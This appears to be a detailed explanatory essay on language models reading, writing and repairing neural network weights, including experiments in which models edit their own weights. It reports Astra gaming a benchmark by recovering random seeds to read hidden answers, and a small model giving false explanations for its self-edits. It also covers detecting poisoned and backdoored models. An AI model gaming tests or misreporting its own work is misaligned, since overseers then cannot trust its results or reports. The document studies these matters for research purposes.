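In language models, Astra did best where a method already existed. Some attention heads, components that move information from one position in a text to another, copy earlier text. Using Python, Astra found every copying head in three small models and flagged no others by multiplying certain weight matrices together, a method interpretability researchers had published years earlier. But when Takehi and colleagues asked which of two language models had been trained to flatter its users, Astra failed in all four attempts to tell from the weights alone.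 It succeeded in all three attempts once it could see where the models' attention went on texts it chose, although random guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

In a related task, Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra could spot a deliberately poisoned model. Given the weights as text, Astra picked out a small language model poisoned during its original training in ten runs out of ten, and one poisoned by later training in seven out of ten. It never found the trigger or described the bad behaviour it set off. Knowing that something is wrong with the weights is useful to a safety auditor, but improving the model would require knowing more.

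### Writing a network that plays Breakout

Takehi and colleagues also gave Astra the source code of Breakout and asked it to write the 20,486 weights of a network that plays the game, in a single reply and without tools. The network scored 517 points on average. A network of the same design that Takehi and colleagues trained for 500 million steps scored 25, but that is a weak comparison, since Goworek and colleagues cite well-tuned training that reached 679. In three runs by Goworek and colleagues, Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307.

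Astra had designed a program and translated it into weights. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero. The first layer computes which column the ball will land in, allowing for bounces off the walls, and the second moves the paddle towards that column. The network ignores the bricks. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Opus 5.5 to translate the weights back into ordinary code, and both produced programs that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 situations tested. When the researchers invented versions of Breakout with the board mirrored or upside down, Astra's networks for those versions scored just as well, so it was not reproducing a network it had seen before.

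Nobody has done anything like this translation with a network trained by gradient descent, except when the network was tiny or the task had a short exact solution, like the modular addition described earlier. In a network trained to play Breakout, nearly all the weights are nonzero, and most are small. Astra's network is about as opaque as the program it came from. It has few nonzero weights, some as large as 1,000, so its neurons behave like switches.

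Recognising handwritten digits is a better test of whether a model can write weights for the tasks networks are normally used for, because no short program does it well. Astra had to write a digit classifier without seeing any images. Its networks averaged 50% accuracy over three runs, recognising most 0s and 1s but only about a fifth of 9s. Guessing would get 10%, so Astra did put some general knowledge of what digits look like into the weights. But comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gets 82%, and a trained network of the same design gets 97%.

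Where a program does exist, turning it into weights gains little. Goworek and colleagues found that every model they tested played better with a program than with a network it had written. The ability to write such networks is also new. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, could write a Breakout program that scored 580, but its networks scored only about 31. Astra's networks score half to two-thirds as much as its programs. Goedecke, who also likens weights to compiled code, concludes that training is normally still the best way to improve them.

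Repairing trained weights is more relevant to self-improvement than writing new ones. In one of Takehi and colleagues' experiments, a network controlling a simulated car had failed in all 256 attempts at a task that required backing up before jumping over an obstacle. Astra read the network's 171,664 weights and edited 3.5% of them in one reply, without tools. The car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. Maier accepts the measurement but notes that it covers one task and one edit.

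### Removing a loop

The repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B attracted most of the attention. In its thinking mode, this model writes out its reasoning before it answers. With the settings Takehi and colleagues used, it often got stuck repeating the same few lines. On MATH-500, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens (words or word fragments).

In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) reconstructs the repair from the published logs. Astra first wrote four pairs of short texts, each containing a piece of productive reasoning and a version of it that went in circles. It ran all eight texts through Qwen and recorded the activity at one layer, a list of 1,024 numbers for each token. It then subtracted the average for the productive texts from the average for the looping ones and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction, *u*, in which the activity moves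 when the model loops. Researchers compute persona vectors in much the same way.

Next, Astra changed the weights that write to this direction. Part of each layer ends in a matrix with 3,584 columns, and each column is itself a list of 1,024 numbers. At every token, the layer multiplies each column by the activity of one neuron, adds up the results and passes them on. A column that points partly along *u* therefore pushes the model towards looping whenever its neuron is active. Astra replaced each chosen column *w* with

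*w*′ = *w* − *α*(*u*·*w*)*u*,

where *u*·*w* measures how far the column points along *u*, and *α* sets the strength of the edit.

Suppose each column had only two numbers, with *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and *w* = (2, 1). Then *u*·*w* = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. With *α* = 1, the new column is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to *u* and no longer pushes the model towards looping. With *α* = 6, it is (2, 1) − 12 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−5.2, −8.6). Its component along *u* has gone from 2 to −10, so the column pushes five times as hard in the opposite direction. In both cases, the part of the column at right angles to *u* stays the same.

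Astra found good values by trial and error on practice problems. The unedited model solved about 9% of them. Editing every column in two of the layers with *α* = 1 raised this to 33%, and *α* = 3 raised it to 48%. The same kind of edit along a random direction gave only 12.5%, so the choice of direction mattered. The final version solved 55%. It used *α* = 6 and edited only the 64 columns in each of the two layers that contributed most to the loop direction on looping text. This changed 131,072 weights (2 layers × 64 columns × 1,024 numbers), but the 1,024 numbers in *u*, the value of *α* and a list of 128 columns determine all these changes.

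After the edit, only 33% of the answers to MATH-500 hit the token limit. Scores rose from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 21.0% to 62.3% on a test of following instructions, which is unrelated to mathematics. As with pleiotropy, one change affected several abilities, but here all the measured effects were good because the same fault had been impairing all of those abilities.

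The patch was small, but finding it took a good deal of work. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reports that Astra could run the model 50 times, each time on up to hundreds of examples, and worked for 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours lost to an outage. Luck may also have played a part, because Takehi and colleagues made only one attempt at each budget. With 25 runs instead of 50, Astra raised the MATH-500 score to only 14.1%. On following instructions, the attempt with 25 runs scored below the attempt with ten.

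### Other ways to the same repair

Goedecke thinks a human researcher would have found this repair, because a competent one would first try writing looping and non-looping texts, comparing the activity and trimming the weights responsible. The prompt had also mentioned looping as a possible problem. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the edit is mathematically a form of activation steering, the technique used with persona vectors. The edited layers add some amount of *u* at each token, depending on which neurons are active. Wang and colleagues do credit Astra with one good idea, which was to compute a direction from short texts it invented. That direction worked substantially better than one computed from Qwen's real output.

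Barry automated the choice of which columns to change and by how much, which took about eight of the ten hours Astra spent developing the edit. Barry treated this choice as a linear program, a problem of minimising a sum subject to linear constraints, which standard software solves quickly. The edit should push the activity at looping tokens away from *u* by at least a set amount and hardly affect tokens in productive reasoning. Among edits that roughly satisfied these constraints, Barry's program looked for the one with the smallest total size, which tends to leave most columns unchanged.

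Two solutions, each taking about a minute, replaced the eight-hour search. The resulting edit changed 16,291 weights, an eighth as many as Astra's 130,188. (A few of the 131,072 weights in Astra's edit evidently kept the same value.) In Barry's tests, the model scored 51.7% on MATH-500 with the new edit and 50.9% with Astra's. The new edit used Astra's direction *u*. Another version used a direction computed from Qwen's own output with a simple detector of repeated text. It involved no language model other than Qwen and still scored 47.8%.

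Ordinary gradients can also identify which weights are worth changing. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned only the Qwen weights with the largest gradients, between 140 and 139,750 of them, on correct answers the model had produced itself. Two to nine minutes of training on one GPU raised the MATH-500 score from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5% when the model could write up to 4,096 tokens. Training 1,398 randomly placed weights raised it to only 16.3%. Gradients are evidently a much better guide than weight size, since training only the largest weights reduced another model to guessing in the experiment described in the previous section.

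| Edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B | How the editor chose the changes | MATH-500 score, up to 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's edit, as Takehi and colleagues measured it | Trial and error by a language model | 48.1% |
| Barry's smaller edit | Astra's direction, then a linear program | 51.7% |
| Syed's full-strength edits | Gradients | 45.6–45.7% |
| Astra's edit, as Syed measured it | Trial and error by a language model | 52.1% |
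| Astra's edit plus a half-strength version of Syed's | Both | 62.2% |

The two kinds of edit complement each other. Syed's edits do better when the model has to be brief (39.5% against 6.7% at about 4,000 tokens), while Astra's does better at full length. Combining them gave the best score, with half as many tokens as Astra's edit alone. So a language model's edit can add something to what the gradient finds. But critics of self-editing reasonably argue that a model choosing weights by inspection has to compete with an alternative that takes very little compute. Here, Astra's diagnosis and choice of test texts were more useful than its long search through the columns.

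### Blocked and missing abilities

Qwen could already solve many of the problems but got stuck before it reached an answer. Astra's edit contained no mathematics. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the unedited model scored between 44% and 52% in an independent re-run with thinking mode off, the default setting. Someone who only wanted answers could have switched thinking mode off and gained about as much as from Astra's edit. In Syed's tests, only the combined edit clearly exceeded the 44–52% range.

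An ability is blocked if the network has learned what a task requires but something else interferes, and missing if the network never learned it. Takehi and colleagues tested this distinction by having Astra edit a second language model, Google's Gemma 3 270M, which is also bad at mathematics but rarely loops. Astra's edits raised Gemma's MATH-500 score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. This result fits the limit on small edits discussed in the previous section, but it comes from one editor and one very small model, so it doesn't prove that no edit could have done better.

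Franzen's headline compares weight-space programming to gene editing, and the comparison fits the treatment for sickle-cell disease well. Both that treatment and Astra's edit counteract a single fault without changing its source. But the treatment would not help a healthy person. Raising a polygenic trait means improving something that already works, and nobody has found a single fault whose removal would raise the intelligence of ordinary people. Getting Gemma to do mathematics is closer to that problem, and the edits achieved almost nothing there.

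A network might still have many blocked abilities, and unblocking them one by one could add up to a large improvement. Nobody knows how many remain in the most capable models. Qwen's developers already warn about the loops in the model's documentation, and developers have good reason to remove such an obvious fault from a leading model before releasing it. Large gains from such repairs are therefore more likely in small or hastily trained models.

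Language models can also learn a task temporarily from examples in a prompt, which is called in-context learning. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) tested whether language models could make this learning permanent by editing another model's weights. It gave them those weights and sixteen examples of a task, then compared their edits with prompting and gradient-based training. The edits could match fine-tuning. Earlier work had found that examples in a prompt act largely by shifting the model's activity in one direction, regardless of the question. An edit that produces the same shift uses an ability the model already has, so this result is more like repairing Qwen than teaching Gemma mathematics.

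### When the weights settle the answer

A few striking cases can't show how often such work succeeds. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, built a much larger test called WEBench, with 210 tasks of ten kinds, including building, repairing, compressing and merging networks and checking claims about them. Astra could write programs to analyse the weights and could run a network up to 50 times, but it could not train anything or fit its answer to a network's output. It passed 1,218 of the 1,461 scored instances, or 83%.

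Astra passed all 448 instances in which the weights and the task description alone determined the answer. In one task, a small network contained six counters, each returning to its starting value after a fixed number of steps, and Astra had to find how long the network's outputs took to repeat. If one counter repeats every 9 steps and another every 10, an output that depends on both can take 90 steps to repeat. With six counters, the answer could exceed ten trillion steps, but a single run covered only 1,024. Astra read the counters from the weights and calculated the answer with a theorem about remainders. It solved all 20 instances without running the network.

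Of the 243 failures, 241 involved weights that a network had learned from data, and in 228 the answer also depended on how the network would behave on real data that Astra did not see. In one such task, Astra had to rewrite the last layer of a photo classifier for 20 breeds of cat and dog so that pairs of similar breeds became single classes. The layer holds a row of weights for each breed, and the network picks the breed whose row gives the highest score. Astra gave each new class the average of the two old rows, or something close to it, and all ten attempts failed.

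Averaging the two breeds' rows of weights is the wrong choice because a photograph shows only one of the breeds. Suppose a photograph scores 10 for the right breed, 2 for its look-alike and 7 for a third breed. The averaged row gives 6, so the third breed wins. Taking the larger of the two weights at each position gives at least 10, because the inputs to this layer are never negative. That rule works on eight of the ten networks, and Astra found it without further help after the researchers mentioned that the inputs were never negative.

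So Astra had the information but didn't check its assumption. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani found the same pattern in the other failures they examined closely. The group of tasks with the most failures involved repairing classifiers that had been retrained on wrongly labelled photographs. In these tasks, Astra chose the size of the repair by judgment every time and never ran the repaired network. Among all the tasks that depended on unseen data, it failed 41% of the instances in which it made no run and 20% of those in which it made at least one. These were different tasks, so the runs themselves may not explain the gap. But the successful repair of Qwen relied on repeated testing, and Astra might well have guessed wrong about *α* without it.

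Some early successes came from cheating, or at least from solving the problem in an unintended way. A random number generator with a short seed had produced the initial weights of some networks, and training had left a few of those weights unchanged. Astra tried to recover the seed in 25 instances and succeeded in 15. It could then regenerate the original weights and read off hidden answers. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani rebuilt these tasks and excluded the affected instances from the score. Astra's passes on one task then fell from four of five instances to none.

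WEBench's small networks help to isolate errors of reasoning but provide little evidence about large models. The learned networks have at most about 400,000 weights, about 2,000 times fewer than Qwen3.5-0.8B, and none of them is a language model. The researchers also added tasks while investigating Astra's failures, so the 83% isn't an estimate of how often weight-space programming works in general.

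### From Astra 6 to Astra 6.2

Newer models do much better on these problems. For each of ten tasks, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani took the three instances on which Astra had done worst, and gave these 30 instances to seven other models. Astra had passed 13 of them. Its successor, Astra 6.2, passed 29, including 16 of the 17 that Astra had failed. On the 15 instances that depended on unseen photographs, passes rose from 1 to 14. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed about three-quarters of the 30, Google's Gemini 4 Neon passed 60%, and none of three open-weight models passed more than 20%.

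Part of the improvement comes from how the researchers chose the instances. A model retested on its worst results will usually do better, because some of those results were bad luck. Astra had passed 59% of all the scored instances of these ten tasks, so a second attempt might have brought it to between 13 and 18 passes out of 30, still well short of 29. The first Astra dates only from September 2026, so any limits behind its failures may not last long, and it would be unwise to conclude from those failures that language models cannot read or repair learned weights.

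The comparison is weaker evidence about opacity than the scores might suggest. Programs of between 2 and about 40 lines solve many of the instances that Astra failed, so the difficulty in those cases was choosing the right method. Astra 6.2 may simply be better at engineering. WEBench did not test whether it can also interpret a large language model's weights.

### Repairs without side effects

Another benchmark, *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), does include language models, with up to 7 billion weights. It has 42 tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. The score for a repair starts as the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves, and falls if the edit damages other abilities. For example, if an edit achieves half of the possible improvement but lowers performance on an unrelated test by 10%, its score drops by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.4. Large edits and heavy use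 of computing power can each lower the score by up to a further 10%.

The models did well at reading small networks and writing new ones. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.74 on reading and 0.83 on writing, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.93 and 0.86. Repairs were harder. Opus 5.5 averaged 0.40, and Sol scored 0.57 but skipped four of the 13 repair tasks. Those four were about language models that get stuck in loops, the same kind of fault that Astra repaired in Qwen. Opus 5.5 scored above zero on three of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on one, and the other two models tested on none. When the models had to fix a language model, none of their repairs worked nearly as well as one fitted with gradients.

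The low scores partly reflect strict rules. Marasini and colleagues gave zero to any run that their software flagged for a possible violation, pending review by a person. They hadn't reviewed any flagged runs when they published, which affected 11 of Opus 5.5's 77 runs. For half of the tasks, their own solution used something the models didn't have, such as gradients, so it isn't certain that those tasks can be solved without it. They tested neither Astra nor Astra 6.2. Still, the results suggest that good models can't yet routinely make repairs like the one to Qwen.

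Marasini and colleagues also tested whether models can tell a blocked ability from a missing one. They requested some repairs that were infeasible because the network had never learned the necessary knowledge, and others that were difficult but possible. A good editor should decline the first kind and attempt the second. The three Claude models scored between 0.485 and 0.5 on each of these tasks, about what guessing would give. Sol averaged 0.26 and the remaining model, DeepSeek v4-flash, averaged 0.18, though runs that ended in a violation or without a valid answer also counted as zero.

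An AI that can't make this distinction could waste a lot of time looking for edits that don't exist. But it can make the distinction from the model's behavior rather than its weights. Qwen's answers showed that it was looping, and switching off its thinking mode showed that it could already do much of the mathematics.

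## What happens when a model examines and edits itself

The argument that opacity slows self-improvement assumes that an AI knows no more about its own weights than a competent outsider with access to them. If this is false, a model might be better at editing itself than any outside expert. Researchers have tested whether models' statements about themselves draw on information that outsiders lack, and in late 2026 two groups let models edit their own weights.

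### Predicting its own behaviour

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to predict properties of its own responses, such as the second character of its reply or whether it would choose a short-term option, without writing out any reasoning. They then trained GPT-4o, a generally more capable model, on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. Llama's predictions were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's, which suggests that they drew on information about itself that was not in the examples. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour by further training, its predictions changed to match, although they had not retrained it to predict.

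Before training, models predicted their own behavior about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to a still modest 49.4%. It didn't help with long outputs such as stories, and the skill didn't carry over to related tasks.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may work out its response internally and then read off the property it was asked about. If so, the advantage comes from running the network. An outsider with the weights can run it too, and would get the second character right nearly every time. GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour less accurately than Llama did because it had only examples of that behaviour, whereas an engineer or an AI trying to improve a network normally has the network itself.

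Researchers call such an advantage privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about itself that an observer with the same behavioural evidence can't. Later studies disagree about how common it is. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) fine-tuned several models to describe the inner workings of a target model, and the target described itself better than other models did, even when they were more capable. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behaviour more than explanations written by models from other families. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports privileged access in leading models, though success on one introspective task didn't readily carry over to another.

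*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models, each with 8 billion weights, to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and found that neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a study in which models were no better at guessing their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is, than at guessing another model's. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence mixed.

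Some of the disagreement may come from which other model each study compares with the model itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found that models explained a target better the more closely they resembled it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) warns that a model can also predict itself better than it predicts another model because the two learned from different data. A very similar model might therefore do almost as well as the model itself, in which case the advantage would come from similarity.

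### Noticing a planted concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether a model can detect concepts inserted into its own activity, which predictions of behaviour don't show. For each of 50 words, Lindsey, working at Anthropic, recorded the model's activity when it was about to answer "Tell me about" that word, and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's activity while the model answered whether it detected an injected thought. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injection before the word appeared in the text. A later report wouldn't count because the model could have worked out the concept by reading its own output.

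Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection, and neither did the other commercial Claude models. The injections also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so they hadn't just made it agreeable. In one failed trial, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything and then added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed", when "ocean" was the injected word. When the question asked only whether it noticed anything unusual, without mentioning injected thoughts, just two of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection.

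How often models made false reports depended heavily on how Anthropic had trained them. Some versions trained to avoid refusing requests often claimed to detect thoughts that nobody had planted. Models trained only to predict text, before any training as assistants, reported a thought no more often when one had been planted than when none had. Even in successful trials, researchers can verify only that the model detected a thought and named the right concept. A model might also describe the thought as intense or intrusive, but Lindsey thinks it may be inventing such details. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

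In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activity during one of them and asked it which one. They also used a small, separate statistical classifier to identify the sentence on the same trials from the model's activity at the last position before the answer. After the model had trained on 8.4 billion tokens of text, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, the rate expected from guessing. At the end of training, the classifier was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

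The comparison was unequal because the classifier had 288 labelled examples to learn from and the model had none, but it still shows that an outside observer can recover more information than the model reports. The classifier also got 37.2% right on an untrained network with random weights. The disturbance evidently leaves a trace that is easy to find, and a model can succeed by detecting it without any general ability to inspect itself. The fully trained model's accuracy also depended on where the disturbance began, falling from 89.6% to 37.7% when the researchers moved it from the first layer to the seventh.

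*Latent Introspection* (2026) found a similar gap in another model with 32 billion weights. The middle layers carried information about which concept the researchers had planted, but the signal weakened in the last layers and had little effect on the answer. External tools have so far been a better way to find out what is happening inside a network than asking it.

### Describing a change to its own weights

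A model that edits itself needs information about its weights as well as its current activity. Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to behave in a particular way can sometimes describe that behavior. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* gives the example of a model that had learned to write insecure code and stated, unprompted, "The code I write is insecure".

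Asking a model about its own behaviour works badly when the behaviour is hidden. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, fine-tuned 4,760 versions of a model, each trained to bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, only if a message began with a secret code. They asked each version what its topic was and graded the guesses out of 5. Without the code, the guesses averaged 1.21 with a direct question and 1.38 with an interrogation of 20 questions.

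They then trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that could be attached to any of these versions, to make each version name its topic. They trained it on 4,660 versions, and on 100 held-out versions the answers averaged 4.76. The adapter worked nearly as well when the secret code was an invisible character, which had not appeared in training. In a second experiment, an adapter learned to recover the headline behind a set of invented news stories on which a model had been fine-tuned.

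So weights can hold a readable record of what training has recently changed, and a model can learn to report it. But the adapter needed thousands of examples with known answers, and one trained on topics was essentially useless for headlines. Wrong descriptions are also a problem. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) uses a similar method and adds a second round of training, in which the correct description competes with descriptions of unrelated behaviours. According to *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), this step is meant to reduce invented self-reports.

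These adapters describe a change that somebody has already made. To improve itself, an AI needs to predict what a further change would do. One could train an adapter to do this by making many edits, measuring the effect of each and using the results as examples, but that would be a large experimental programme, quite different from introspection.

### A model with 27 billion weights edits itself

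In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3.5-27B try to improve its own mathematics. They told the model that the weights were its own and gave it a file of its graded answers to practice problems. It could read and change the weights with Python programs and run the edited network up to 20 times per session. The software blocked gradients and any form of training. The model ran on the original weights while it worked, so a bad edit couldn't impair its reasoning.

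The researchers also gave the model a good deal of guidance. They instructed it to study its unfinished answers first, find the components behind the failure, and keep an edit only if it helped on fresh problems. One of the functions they supplied weakened a chosen direction in a weight matrix, the kind of edit Astra had used on a much smaller Qwen model. The model still had to choose the direction, the layers and the strength.

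The model had an easily seen fault, its main one, which was running out of tokens before reaching a conclusion. With a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, this happened in about 80% of its answers, but 96% of those it finished were right. In the first session, a higher token limit allowed fewer tests, and the model withdrew its edit. In the second, it edited several late layers, which mostly made things worse, and then moved to an early one. There it compared 20 finished answers with 20 unfinished ones and removed 5% of the difference between them from two matrices. On 490 unseen problems, with eight answers to each, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, which was barely statistically significant.

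Fan and colleagues then changed the procedure so that the model could compare up to four edits at once. Before the model decided whether to submit an edit, the software tested it on practice problems that the model couldn't see. The model withdrew from five of the first eight sessions, three times after every edit it tried had failed its own tests and twice after the final check. In the other three sessions, it submitted edits that gained 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points. Only the first gain could be due to chance.

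The best edit, from session 8, was also the simplest. Three-quarters of the layers in Qwen3.5 models use linear attention, which stores the preceding text in a fixed-size memory and gradually forgets it. In all 48 of these layers, the model added 0.5 to a setting that makes them forget faster. According to the model's explanation, this would keep long reasoning from getting stuck.

The gains came from the model finishing more answers. An unfinished answer counts as wrong, so dividing the share of correct answers by the share of finished answers shows how often the model was right when it finished.

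| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Correct | Ran out of tokens | Correct among finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 57.2% | 33.6% | 86.1% |
| Edited in session 2 | 61.3% | 28.8% | 86.1% |
| Edited in session 8 | 63.8% | 26.1% | 86.3% |

The last column hardly changes. Some of the newly finished answers may have been to harder problems, so the edits could have improved the reasoning slightly, but the totals can be explained without any such improvement. Only 5.6% of the unedited model's answers ended in a loop, so most of the unfinished ones were just long. A higher length limit would presumably have let some of them finish, but it would have required more computation for every answer, while the edit adds none once made.

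Every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before, so the sessions did not build on one another. Fan and colleagues plot the accuracy of "the model in use", which rises from 57.2% to 57.8%, then 61.3%, then 63.8%. The line rises because the three edits happened to come in order of quality. Three results would fall in that order by chance one time in six. If session 8 had come first, the same procedure would have replaced its edit with two worse ones. Nobody has reported what happens when this model edits a version that already contains a successful edit.

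The final check was also a rough guide. It showed the same 2.5-point gain for the edits from sessions 1 and 8, but on the unseen problems the session 1 edit gained almost nothing and the session 8 edit gained 6.6 points. The check used the shorter token limit to save time, and an edit that helps short answers may help long ones much more or much less.

### Repairing a damaged copy, and failing to

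When an edit fails, it's hard to tell whether the editor made a mistake or no useful edit existed. Fan and colleagues therefore created a fault that they knew could be repaired. They overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix in a copy of Qwen3.5-27B with random numbers 200 times larger than usual. The copy could no longer solve any of the test problems. They told the undamaged model only that some values in the copy were corrupt.

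The model first attributed the damage to the earliest layers and made edits that didn't help. It then compared the largest weight in each matrix with the median one. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 in the others it measured. The model capped the extreme weights in the damaged matrix, but also in 19 undamaged ones. The repaired copy solved 33.0% of 200 unseen problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. On tests with images, which the model had not used during the repair, accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

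When the researchers later applied parts of the repair separately, capping only the damaged matrix restored accuracy to 55.0%. The model had found that fault but had not determined that it was the only one, and its 19 unnecessary changes left accuracy 22 points lower.

The fault was also unusually easy to see. Noise 20 or 60 times the usual size left the model working about as well as before, so the researchers had to make the damage extreme to create anything to repair. A programmer who listed the largest weights in each matrix would have found the fault quickly. Finding one such fault is little evidence that a model could improve an ability to which millions of weights each contribute.

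Smaller models in the same family could do none of this. The 2B model (2 billion weights) made no edits. Most of the programs it wrote crashed, and at one point it described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4B model mainly added random noise to its weights. The edited network solved nothing in any of its 17 tests, but the model kept adding edits and withdrew them only at the end. The 9B model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests couldn't reveal any harm. The edit it submitted lowered its accuracy on unseen problems from 47.5% to zero. The 4B and 9B models also submitted repairs for damaged copies of themselves, but neither repaired copy solved any problems.

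Fan and colleagues conclude that self-editing emerges with scale. Their evidence comes from one family of models, with one complete session per size for each task and extra sessions only for the largest model. Under the same token limit as the others, the 27B model also failed to improve itself, although it recognised this and withdrew. Models of different sizes differed most clearly in how they responded to their own test results.

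### A much smaller model succeeds

*Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong et al., 2026) got large gains from a model smaller than any that had failed. Qwen3.5-0.8B, which Astra had repaired, both proposed the edits and solved the problems. It saw a list of 318 blocks of weights, picked one or two, and received some statistics and sample values from them. It then chose a simple operation, such as multiplying 16 of the weights by −0.5.

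A separate program did everything else. It forced the proposed edits into a valid format, applied each to a copy of the model and tested the copy on two batches of practice problems. If the copy did better overall and no worse on either batch, the copy replaced the model and proposed the next edit. Unlike in Fan and colleagues' sessions, successful edits accumulated, and each changed the model as both editor and solver.

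The best initial runs raised scores from 11.8% to 61.0% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 7.0% to 24.7% on MATH-500. Letting some edited models continue raised the best scores to 62.2% on GSM8K and 32.2% on MATH-500. One model more than tripled its MATH-500 score by changing 16 numbers. Astra's edit scored higher in the same evaluation, with 66.9% on GSM8K and 49.5% on MATH-500.

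The model that reached 61.0% gave a false reason for its key edit. It had read that the average of one block of weights was −1.979. It then multiplied another block by this number and added the same number to the first block. It wrote that the weights had been multiplied by about −1.979 by mistake and that it was removing this error, which would have required dividing. Other explanations were empty or described a different block. The full explanation for one edit that the program kept was "The cost of one chair is $11," which the model had copied from an answer to a practice problem.

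Where the model edited depended on how the researchers ordered the list of blocks. When the list was in layer order, 62% of the valid edits went to the first layer, compared with 2.9% when it was shuffled, which is slightly less than that layer's share of the blocks. The 15 best models from the ordered list all had an edit to the same first-layer block, which controls how quickly that layer forgets. That block was a good place to edit, but it was also near the top of the list.

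The model made 11,580 proposals. The program rejected 69% of them as invalid, mostly because they repeated an earlier edit or broke a rule in the instructions, and it kept only 12% of the rest. With the shuffled list, each test used only 64 problems, and one extra correct answer was enough for an edit to pass, so luck often decided which edits passed. More than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit lowered the score on separate validation problems.

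### Why random search is the right control

A procedure that tries many changes and keeps those that test well can find improvements even if the changes are chosen at random. Suppose that one random edit in 50 is helpful and that each run tries 22 edits. Each run then has a 36% chance of trying at least one helpful edit, and among 24 runs, some almost certainly will. The best run will therefore have an impressive score. Comparing that run with the original model shows that the procedure works, but not that the language model contributed anything.

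To measure how much the language model's choices contribute, researchers have to replace the model with a random number generator and keep everything else the same, including the number of attempts, the tests and the selection of the best runs. The difference between the two results is the contribution of the model's choices. Animal breeding shows how much repeated attempts, testing and selection can achieve on their own.

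Ling and colleagues ran this control with the shuffled list. On GSM8K, the best model from random search scored 32.8%, and the best self-edited model scored 31.9%. On MATH-500, self-editing reached 17.3%, while random search found no improvement with the same number of attempts and reached 13.6% with about 70% more. The small model's choices therefore helped on the harder problems but had no measurable benefit on the easier ones.

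The 61.0% came from the ordered list, but the researchers didn't run random search with that list. Random search might have found the same edits, or it might have spread its attempts over all 24 layers and missed the one that mattered. An order that leads the editor to the first layer is a kind of hint, even though the researchers didn't intend one. A fairer control would be a random editor that also favours whatever comes first in the list.

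The researchers also tried 352 random edits one at a time for each set of problems. Most had no detectable effect or did harm, especially the large ones. But multiplying 4,096 weights by −2 raised the GSM8K score to 22.3%, and another random edit raised the MATH-500 score to 14.0%. A simpler edit that Astra had published alongside its best one, which set 256 columns of a matrix to zero, gave similar scores of 22.0% and 13.8%. Astra's best edit scored far higher than any of the random edits. It used a direction measured from the model's activity, which a random generator would almost never produce.

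Random edits can work here because looping was keeping the model from solving math problems, and many different changes can stop a model from repeating itself. Across the edited models, accuracy fell almost linearly as the share of unfinished answers rose.

Typical runs did considerably worse than the best. Before the search began, Ling and colleagues chose six runs for each set of problems to test regardless of how they turned out. With the ordered list, these gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500, while the best runs gained 49.2 and 17.7. Gains varied widely on the validation problems for GSM8K, where 11 of the 24 runs gained more than 23 points and the other 13 gained less than 10.

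Continuing ordinary runs didn't help much either. Three runs, also chosen in advance, started from models already among the best on MATH-500. After eight more rounds, one had gained three points, one was back at its starting score, and one had fallen from 28.4% to 23.4%.

### Understanding, search and scale

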